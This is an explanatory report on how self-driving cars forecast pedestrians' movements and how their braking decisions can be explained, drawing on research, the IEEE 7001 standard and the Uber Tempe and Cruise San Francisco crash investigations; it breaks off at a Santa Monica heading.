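# Explaining the Decisions and Motion Predictions of Autonomous Systems That Operate Around People

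## What does an autonomous system predict about people, and what is an explanation of it?

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people must predict what those people will do next. A car at city speed can need 25 metres to stop, so braking only once a pedestrian has stepped into the road is often too late. Several times a second, the software estimates where each nearby person and vehicle is likely to be over the next few seconds. Engineers call this estimate a trajectory prediction, or motion forecast. In a self-driving vehicle, the prediction is made by the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as inside a mapped city.

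Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports in its technical post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its cars have driven well over 100 million miles fully autonomously. Neural networks do much of the forecasting in current systems. These are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, which a training program sets using recorded traffic. No engineer wrote a rule for when a pedestrian will cross, so nobody can look one up to explain why a car braked on a street that seemed empty. Passengers, engineers, crash investigators and courts may all want an explanation, for different reasons. The explanation they can get depends on how the system turns sensor data into a decision to brake.

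### From sensors to brakes

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of a self-driving car into perception, planning and prediction, and control. A finer division makes a single decision easier to follow. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 30 m ahead.

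Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street, and a detection network converts the recordings into labelled objects, such as a pedestrian 30 m ahead at the road's edge. A single detection doesn't show how the person has moved, so tracking links detections of the same person over time into a past path. *HiMAP* (2026), a paper on motion forecasting, assigns this step to a "data association module". Trajectory prediction extends the path into the future. The planner then chooses the car's own path, including the route, the manoeuvre (carry on, slow or stop) and the exact speed at each moment. Control turns the plan into commands to the brakes, throttle and steering. By then new sensor readings have arrived, and the process repeats.

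An engineer can inspect every hand-over in such a chain, which is why Kuznietsov and colleagues consider errors easier to trace in modular designs. End-to-end designs remove some of the hand-overs or make them less distinct. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a system end-to-end when training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or planned path. The simplest version makes no forecast. In conditional imitation learning, an example from *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), a network maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command (such as an instruction to turn left) directly to a driving action. If a car of that kind slowed for the pedestrian, its software would contain no probability of crossing for an engineer to inspect.

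Most current research systems keep some intermediate steps, as Guan and colleagues stress. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, still detects, tracks, maps and forecasts, but its designers organised these tasks around the final plan. Its parts exchange learned "queries", lists of numbers that carry more information than a finished forecast would, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024). So UniAD can output a forecast for the pedestrian, but that forecast may leave out information that affected the plan.

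Waymo describes a design somewhere in between. One component fuses the sensor data into recognisable objects and embeddings, which are internal numbers that don't translate directly into words. A decoder uses both to predict how other road users will move and to generate the car's own path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. An explanation of why such a car braked might have to start from the generated path or from the check.

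### A forecast is a set of futures

A person at a kerb could do several different things next, all consistent with their past movement. Forecasters therefore output a small set of modes, each a distinct future, such as "waits" or "crosses", with its probability. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a mode as a sequence of future positions plus a confidence score between 0 and 1. *SWIFT* (2026) adds a measure of spread around each predicted position, so a mode is more like a fuzzy corridor than a line. In the notation of *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the forecaster estimates $p(Y \mid X, I)$, the distribution of future positions $Y$ given the past states $X$ of all road users and the setting $I$, which consists of the map and traffic lights.

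Motion forecasters often work from limited inputs. The model in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022) receives each road user's position, speed, acceleration and rate of turning at each instant, and a flag for pedestrian or vehicle. It represents lanes as sequences of points, each marked if it belongs to a stop line, crosswalk or traffic light. To capture the influence of other road users, it links a pedestrian and a vehicle if they are less than 20 m apart. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the most widely used forecasting datasets mainly supply tracked histories and maps instead of raw camera images, though some newer methods forecast directly from sensor data. Limited inputs rule out some explanations. A forecaster that received only positions, speeds and a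 map cannot have based its output on the pedestrian looking at the car.

The time spans are short too. *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Modal Motion Prediction* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same Spanish-Swedish group, compares the main datasets. Waymo's dataset provides one second of history for predicting the next eight seconds, and nuScenes provides two seconds for predicting the next six. The paper also proposes an extra layer that groups predicted paths into named intentions. A raw forecast consists of coordinates, so somebody has to decide which sets of coordinates count as "crosses".

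The probabilities are somewhat suspect. Zhou and colleagues point out that each training scene shows only the one future that took place, so the network is never shown the alternatives whose probabilities it must estimate. A common training method corrects only the mode nearest to what happened, which tends to produce near-duplicate paths with scores that are hard to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues do not require the scores to sum to 1, because they regard the ranking as enough for a planner. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) state in *RACP* that predicted probabilities are usually of poor quality and that a planner that relies on them entirely could cause a collision.

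### Why the car brakes for something that probably will not happen

In this invented example, the forecast for the pedestrian over the next 4 seconds is "stays" 0.60, "crosses" 0.30 and "walks along the pavement" 0.10. The car is 30 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s, so it would arrive in 3 seconds, within the forecast period. Ignoring brake delay and any safety gap, its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is speed and $a$ is deceleration. This is 25 m at a gentle 2 m/s² and 12.5 m at a firm 4 m/s². The car can therefore hold its speed for another 0.5 seconds (5 m) and still stop gently, or for 1.75 seconds (17.5 m) and still stop firmly.

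The planner's response depends on how it uses the forecast. Some planners read only the most likely mode; *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) includes one as a baseline. If that mode is "stays", nothing in the forecast would make such a planner slow down. A planner could also average the futures. If a crossing pedestrian covers 6 m in 4 seconds and the others remain at the kerb line, the average position after 4 seconds is 1.8 m into the road, where no mode places anyone at that moment. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), a paper on networks that predict how a scene will evolve, warns of this problem and adds that the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses the average or the full distribution.

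Contingency planners keep the alternatives apart. They choose one shared action for the next moment, followed by a separate continuation for each mode. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, write the problem, slightly simplified, as

$$\min \sum_m p(m)\, C_m \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_m \le 0 \ \text{ for every } m,$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of mode $m$, $C_m$ is the cost of the car's path if that mode comes true, and $g_m \le 0$ stands for hard limits such as stopping short of a crossing pedestrian. The costs count in proportion to probability. The limits apply in full, however unlikely the mode.

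A simplified version of the sum shows why gentle braking can be the better choice in the invented scene. Suppose the planner compares two actions for the next second, after which the pedestrian's intention will be clear. Suppose also that it minimizes only discomfort, measured as squared acceleration added up over time. If the pedestrian does not cross, a car that has slowed takes one more second to regain its speed.

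| Next second | Braking then needed if the pedestrian crosses | Cost if "crosses" (0.30) | Cost otherwise (0.70) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 25.0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 18.8 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Braking is narrowly better than holding speed because the predicted probability that the pedestrian will cross is 0.30. If it were below about 0.24, holding speed would be better. An explanation that gave only the most likely forecast ("the system expected the pedestrian to stay") would report that forecast accurately, but it wouldn't explain the braking and would, if anything, make it look like a fault.

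Phiquepal and Toussaint simulated a harder case of the same kind. A car at 48 km/h approaches three pedestrians, each with a 0.15 chance of crossing, so the probability that none crosses is 0.61. Their contingency planner brakes mildly while keeping a full stop possible. A worst-case planner, which assumes the nearest pedestrian will cross, brakes much harder. Over 30 minutes of simulated driving with 20 pedestrians per kilometre, 5% of whom crossed, the contingency planner averaged 10.7 m/s, against 7.8 for the worst-case planner and 12.6 for one with perfect foreknowledge. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, compare contingency planning to a human driver getting ready to brake at a crosswalk hidden from view. They argue that a planner should keep a response open to each outcome until the other party commits, regardless of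 the outcome's estimated probability.

Driving on can also be a sensible choice. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) simulates nearly the same geometry, with a car travelling at 10 m/s. Its planner keeps a constant speed when the pedestrian is 30 m away and yields when the distance is 40 m. The pedestrian model starts from a much lower chance of crossing (its formula gives about 8% for a car three seconds away that shows no sign of slowing). The cost function balances the car's comfort and progress against the pedestrian's waiting time, using weights the researchers chose. With other weights, the same forecast could lead to a different decision.

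Their model also accounts for the fact that a pedestrian who sees a car slow down becomes more likely to cross. The sum above leaves this effect out, and Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge that they do too. Gentle braking could raise the probability of "crosses" above 0.30 in the next forecast. Amann and colleagues have not yet tested their planner with real pedestrians, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

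### What there is to explain

A person who asks "why did it brake?" may be asking about any of four things.

| Object of explanation | Answer in the invented scene |
|---|---|
| What the system detected | A pedestrian standing at the kerb, 30 m ahead |
| What it expected | "Stays" 0.60, "crosses" 0.30, "walks along the pavement" 0.10 |
| What it chose | Braking at 1 m/s² for one second |
| Why it expected or chose that | For the forecast: whatever in the pedestrian's track, the other traffic or the map raised "crosses" to 0.30. For the plan: the costs and limits that put braking ahead |

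A computer can log detections, forecasts and plans as they occur if the design represents them as separate quantities. Causes are harder to record, because a log of what happened does not show what would have happened otherwise. In their paper on explainable prediction, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues adopt a causal test. An explanation has to supply at least one of the following: the main factors in the decision, whether different factors would have changed it, or whether similar cases lead to different decisions. A dashboard outline around the pedestrian supplies none of these. The statement "With a crossing probability of 0.20 the car would have held its speed" supplies the second. It is a counterfactual explanation, an account of what the system would have output had some input been different.

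The vocabulary is unsettled, and Kuznietsov and colleagues complain that writers use the terms interchangeably. Transparency is the broadest term. In their usage, it comes from measures such as documentation, standards and risk assessment that let people understand a system and use it in an informed way. A car's maker provides transparency by publishing that the system forecasts pedestrians' motion 4 seconds ahead and brakes for unlikely crossings, but this doesn't explain why the system assigned this pedestrian 0.30.

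Interpretability is a property of the system itself. A system is interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the process that caused it. The two-row cost comparison is interpretable because anyone with a calculator can check why the option with a cost of 7.0 was chosen over the one with a cost of 7.5. The network that supplied the 0.30 is too complex to meet this definition.

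People usually explain such a network with a post hoc explanation, which they derive after training without changing how the model decides. For example, an engineer could delete the last half-second of the pedestrian's movement, run the forecaster again and see whether the probability of "crosses" falls. Other post hoc methods give each input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the prediction.

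An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that an explanation attached to an output "may not accurately reflect the causal chain" behind it. They also distinguish justification, which defends a decision as good without describing how the system reached it. For example, "slowing down near pedestrians is prudent" justifies the braking in the scene but may have nothing to do with what caused it.

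Suppose two cars both brake at 1 m/s² and display "Slowing: 30% chance that the pedestrian will cross". The first uses the cost-weighing planner from the table and can brake firmly later if needed. The second uses a planner that may never brake harder than 2 m/s² and replans once a second. If the second car held its speed for one second, it would have 20 m left but need 25 m to stop, so the hard limit forces it to brake at any crossing probability above zero. The message is therefore faithful only in the first car, because the second would have braked the same way at 3%. A passenger cannot tell the two cars apart, but an engineer with access to both planners can do so by lowering the probability to 5% and running them again. The first car then holds its speed, while the second still brakes.

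## Who needs an explanation, and for what?

In the shared scene, a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes gently for a pedestrian standing at the kerb 30 m ahead who will probably stay there. At least eight kinds of people might want to know why. They would use the answer for different decisions, and some have years to decide while others have a second or two. The times under 5 seconds below come from the scene, and the longer ones are rough estimates.

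| Audience | Decision | What they need to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Whether to sit tight or press the stop button | That the car has noticed the pedestrian and is slowing for them | A few seconds |
| Safety driver (an employee who sits ready to take over during testing) | Whether to take over | Whether the car has detected the pedestrian, and what it will do next | Under 1.75 seconds |
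| Remote operator (a person outside the vehicle who advises or authorises it without driving it) | Whether to approve what the car proposes | What is holding the car up, and its options | Seconds to minutes, often with the car stopped |
| Bystander (here, the pedestrian) | Whether to step into the road | Whether the car will stop | Under 3 seconds |
| Engineer | What to change | Which inputs, costs or limits produced the braking | Days or weeks |
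| Approval authority | Whether to allow the design on the road | How the system behaves across many situations | Months |
| Crash investigator | What to recommend so that it does not happen again | What the system detected, expected and chose at each moment | Months, using data from the time |
| Court | Who is responsible | Whether the company's account is true, and whether a reasonable design would have avoided the harm | Years |

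The safety driver has 1.75 seconds, the longest the car can hold its speed and still stop by braking firmly. Reading a sentence and moving a foot to the brake would use up most of that time, so an explanation that arrives with the emergency is nearly useless. A safety driver needs to see continuously, before any emergency, what the car has detected.

According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), cars that sometimes hand control back to a driver need transparency for safety, while in fully automated cars it may serve mainly trust and comfort. This seems about right for people inside the car, but it leaves out pedestrians, who can be hurt if they misread either kind.

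Even a true explanation will not suit everyone. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international specification, allows an explanation for an end user to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. "Slowing for a pedestrian" is a reasonable compromise for a passenger, but it would be of little use to a crash investigator. The specification also counts a mere justification as an explanation, so a supplier contracted to provide "an explanation" in this sense could comply by stating that "slowing down near pedestrians is prudent".

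### A standard with graded levels

IEEE 7001-2021 is meant to make transparency measurable for each audience separately. The engineers' association IEEE published it in March 2022, and it covers vehicles with automated driving systems, among other things (IEEE, 2022). The draft, presented in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. Explainability is the part of this that non-experts can use.

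The draft standard lists five groups that benefit from it: users; the general public and bystanders; safety certification agencies; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. It omits engineers because it treats them as the people who apply it. A remote operator presumably counts as a user, as the staff who run a cleaning robot do in one of the paper's examples.

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each level describes a property that an assessor can judge to be present or absent. A high level for one group implies nothing about the others, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore say it is misleading to report only that a system is "compliant", and want the result for each group reported.

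The investigators' scale is cumulative. The middle column summarizes the draft's levels for robots, and the right-hand column applies those levels to a version of the scene in which the pedestrian steps out and the car hits them.

| Level | What the draft requires | What the investigator would have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings that can be played back | Footage of a pedestrian at the kerb, with no sign of whether the car detected them |
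| 2 | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The raw lidar and camera data, and the moment the brakes came on |
| 3 | The same log in an established format, plus high-level decisions | An entry for the decision to slow down |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Ideally, the 0.30 forecast for "crosses" and the costs of 7.0 and 7.5 that the planner compared |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A replay with the predicted paths drawn over the street |

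The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why. Level 4 is the first level on this scale that covers the "why". Winfield and colleagues apply the scale to an invented hospital vacuum cleaner and stop at level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, but neither reason applies to a car with a neural forecaster.

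Level 4 is still loosely defined, since a log entry reading "pedestrian near road" might count as a reason, and so might the full forecast with its costs. The larger gap is in checking accuracy. The draft's scale for users includes a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 and a "what would you do if...?" function at level 4. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, point out that the standard does not address how anyone would know that an answer matches the actual reason. The definition requires honesty, but an assessor who only checks that the function exists could pass one that gives made-up answers. Winfield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a log should include the system's own interpretation of events, which could introduce errors, and they warn that explanations can make people overconfident.

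### From "explainable" to a requirement that can fail

"The system shall be explainable" is a poor requirement because no test could show that a system fails to meet it. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) watched eight practitioners at the manufacturer Daimler Truck try to write better requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a real feature that detects people alongside a truck. The practitioners thought aloud while using nine established requirements engineering (RE) techniques, three each for finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do.

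They ran into trouble almost at once because they did not agree on what an explanation was. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted towards discussing performance and safety, which were easier to measure. When they wrote requirements in structured sentences, they had trouble separating explainability from fairness and accountability, and were unsure how to make it verifiable. This vagueness persisted into the checking stage, when they often discussed whether the wording was clear rather than whether an explanation would help anybody.

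These are early findings from one company. Only two or three people tried each technique, and the study included no comparison with an ordinary requirement, which might have caused some of the same problems. The participants were all engineers or researchers, and no truck drivers or cyclists took part to say what they needed to know.

In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) address the missing definition. They distil nine requirements for systems that explain themselves, including timing, scope, presentation and content suited to the audience. The two most demanding are correctness, meaning that the explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and "goodness", meaning that it must also measurably improve someone's understanding. They include both in the definition of an explanation, so a false one would not count. They applied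 the list to two invented cases, a passenger whose car changes route and an ambulance driver approaching a junction, but did not test it on people. Correctness in their sense looks out of reach for a neural forecaster, because nobody can deduce a readable reason from the millions of numbers that exactly describe it.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) starts from the questions people will ask. Its example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. An operator might ask why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, and the answer (an obstacle on the way to B) comes from stored records. An inspector might ask why it can't go to waypoint X. To answer, the explaining component has the decision-making software try the instruction in a dry run, then reports which rule stopped it, such as the minimum distance from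 a storage drum. An approval authority could use dry runs to probe safety rules without putting anyone at risk. The design depends on sending all information through one logical decision-maker and limiting neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising images. In the shared scene, the system could report the 0.30 and the resulting plan, but not why the forecaster produced 0.30. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

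A usable requirement needs a trigger, an audience, content, a deadline and a check on accuracy. One for the passenger in the scene might read:

> When the planner commands braking of 0.5 m/s² or more and the lane ahead is clear, the cabin display shall show the passenger the cause within 1 second. If the cause is a predicted movement, the display shall identify the person, the movement and its probability. An assessor shall replay 200 randomly chosen events in which the display cited a predicted movement, cut that movement's probability to one-sixth, add the difference to the probability of "stays", and change nothing else. The planner shall then hold the vehicle's speed in at least 190 of the 200 replays.

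In the scene, the assessor would lower the probability of "crosses" from 0.30 to 0.05, the same change that distinguished the two cars at the end of the first section. Both cars display the message about a 30% chance of crossing. It would pass in the cost-weighing car but fail in the other, whose maker would have to display a more accurate explanation. If a display gave a false reason one time in ten, and the car still braked in those replays, the display would have only about a 1% chance of passing. The thresholds are invented, but a supplier and an assessor could at least argue about them.

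The check follows Winikoff and colleagues, who recommend changing the stated reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They also propose looking for pairs of situations where everything the explanation mentions is the same but the system acts differently. If the car brakes for one pedestrian at the kerb and not for another, "pedestrian at the kerb" can't be the whole reason. Neither test shows that a passenger understands what 30% means. Assessing that, the "goodness" Leue and colleagues describe, would require a trial with passengers, who might have to say afterwards what the car had been guarding against. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* and found that most proposals were still conceptual and that the field had no standard way to evaluate them.

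### Would testing do instead?

Perhaps the effort spent explaining these systems would be better spent making cars hit fewer people. Medicine has precedents for judging a treatment by its results rather than by an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. By the same reasoning, a regulator should count a fleet's collisions and not worry much about how the forecaster makes its predictions. If an opaque forecaster misses fewer pedestrians than an interpretable one, requiring the interpretable one will lead to more deaths.

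Doubts about the explanations themselves strengthen this case. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, report the criticism that post hoc methods merely rationalise a decision.

Robbins (2019) raises a different objection in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, that the need for an explanation comes from the harm a particular decision can do, not from the use of AI, so a blanket rule would burden harmless uses. The "catch" is that an explanation only helps people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and he argues that they could program those considerations directly, without machine learning.

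The catch seems weak for motion forecasting, because an engineer can recognise a bad reason without being able to write the correct rule. If "crosses" rose to 0.30 because somebody behind a wall 60 m away turned round, the engineer would know that was a fault. Robbins's argument is also hard to use in defence of opaque cars. He concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, and he grants that an explanation would be useful after a self-driving car had swerved into a barrier and killed its passenger.

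Rare failures are the hardest to test for. A regulator who wants 95% confidence that a fleet causes less than one death per 100 million miles would need it to drive about 300 million miles without a death ($-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, times 100 million), assuming a constant risk. Waymo's total in 2025 was well over 100 million, and a major software update weakens the case for counting the earlier miles. The argument for testing is strong for minor collisions, which are far more common and so provide evidence sooner. Simulation can add miles cheaply, but they are useful only to the extent that the simulation resembles the world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation until trials on hardware exposed its limits.

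Crash counts don't show engineers what to repair, either. A fleet might brake needlessly at one kerb in a thousand because of the forecaster, the cost weights or a mislabelled crosswalk on the map, and each needs a different fix. Engineers can sometimes retrain on the failures and test again without learning the cause. That may work for a common fault, but after a single strange crash they have very little data to retrain on.

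A law could make the operator pay for every injury, whatever the cause, so Winfield and colleagues go too far when they state that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. But compensation wouldn't settle whether somebody had been careless, for example by giving collisions too little weight in the system's planning. A court would need the weights and the motion forecast to decide that.

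The aspirin comparison is weakest for pedestrians. A patient can refuse a drug, but a pedestrian never agreed to share the street with the car, and good average performance doesn't help wheelchair users if the system forecasts their movements badly. Testers can find such a gap if they think to measure results for wheelchair users separately. A review of the debate in medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against opaque systems compelling where they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole. A driverless car does act autonomously, braking in response to its forecasts without a human checking them first. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that explanations are partly for the people a decision affects, so that they can have warranted trust in it. He treats providing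 explanations as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it.

A large and well-measured safety advantage could justify using a forecaster that nobody can interpret, but it would not justify failing to keep a log. Recording the forecast, the costs and the limits does not affect the forecaster's accuracy, and that record provides much of what investigators and courts need.

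## What have crash investigations needed to learn about a vehicle's predictions?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental automated driving system (ADS). The safety driver was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber, which let investigators trace what the software had detected, what it had predicted and which actions it had selected in the seconds before impact.

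### Tempe: a forecast that kept losing its history

The timeline below condenses the one in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
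| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying put and following the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
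| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | – | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The software's method explains these seemingly bizarre predictions. It predicted an object's path by combining its tracked movement with a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane got the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it treated the woman as newly detected each time, even though she was crossing the road throughout.

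The software could have used the woman's measured velocity to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to the lack of a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalkers.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay in braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. It did not warn the safety driver that the wait had begun. It then braked to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

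Within those limits, and ignoring any lag in the brakes, the car needed about 42 m to stop. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash and about 22 m away at 1.2 seconds. If the software had predicted at 2.6 seconds that the woman would be in the car's path, the car would have had room to stop. Instead, it had just relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay where she was.

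The car slowed from about 45 to 40 mph before the alarm because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. Someone with only a speed recording could easily have concluded that it was reacting to her.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk management among the contributing factors. The prediction fault falls under poor risk management, as a known type of limitation that Uber had not adequately guarded against.

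### Could anyone state the same fault in a neural forecaster?

In the Tempe crash, each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded the record of how she had been moving. A jury could understand that explanation, and engineers could use it to fix the fault. Uber changed the software to keep the history after a change of label. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is a company's claim about its own product, but somebody with the log and the software could check it.

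That sentence was possible because engineers had written the rule. But a neural forecaster connected to the same tracker would have received the same truncated history, and an investigator could have discovered this by inspecting its inputs, without understanding the network. So investigators can still find some faults when the forecast is learned.

It would be harder to explain why a forecaster that received five full seconds of sideways movement still gave "stays" a probability of 0.90. The log would record the error exactly, but there would be no rule to quote as its cause. Engineers could add a crosswalk to the map, or remove the bicycle, and run the forecaster again. They might find that the same movement produces "crosses" when the map has a crosswalk. That would be a real finding about this case, but they still wouldn't know what to change in the network, or whether retraining had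 fixed the problem on other streets. The Tempe timeline already has a small gap of this kind. It shows that the labels alternated, but not what in the lidar data caused this.

### San Francisco: a wrong inference about what the car had hit

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a learned model to predict how other road users would move. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

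Cruise (2024) filed two accounts of this with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials. Both firms were working for Cruise. Exponent describes the forecaster as an "end-to-end deep learning-based prediction model", but much of what follows is blacked out in the public version. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) criticises the heavy redaction and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

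The forecasts before the crash seem to have been fairly good. The car had correctly identified both the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either of them would enter the car's path. It did not check whether one might hit the other, or where the woman would land. The fault was in how the planner used the forecasts, and it too can be stated in plain words despite the neural network.

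Exponent counts this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor, but concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion seems somewhat inconsistent with Exponent's own timings. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent calculates that a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the second impact. The software therefore had about two seconds to react. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

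The dragging had a different cause. After an impact, the software determined where on the car it had occurred from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman was lying so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car rather than in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact. It therefore had the car pull over in the outermost lane, a milder response than an emergency stop.

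The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because it treated a mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction, and the software never registered that a person was underneath.

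Exponent's analysis also found that the software had intermittently lost its "pedestrian" label for the woman, much as Uber's had in Tempe, but that this did not contribute to the dragging because the rules for responding to a collision treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian.

### What Cruise told officials

The next morning, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sent Cruise a list of questions. It wanted to know the "ADS predicted path of the pedestrian", and whether the car or a remote assistant could tell that she was trapped.

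Quinn Emanuel reconstructs what happened next from 88 interviews and over 205,000 documents. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, one of the company's lawyers thought the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play a 45-second video that showed it, then answer questions. But the presenter's internet connection kept failing, NHTSA's staff did not see the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later. Its first two written reports to the agency, after one day and ten days, left out the dragging, and the third, on 3 November, included it.

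California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thinks that Cruise probably played the full video, but that officials may well have been unable to see the end. A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter. Cruise employees say they did discuss the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport agencies. Cruise's press staff kept telling journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately, hours after senior staff knew otherwise.

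The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not interview any of the regulators. Even if the video had played perfectly, it would not have answered NHTSA's question, because footage of the street shows neither the predicted path nor the false record of a side impact.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and NHTSA opened a defect investigation, which led to a recall. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees. Later in 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with the Justice Department in which it admitted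 filing a false report.

### Santa Monica: comparison with a modelled driver

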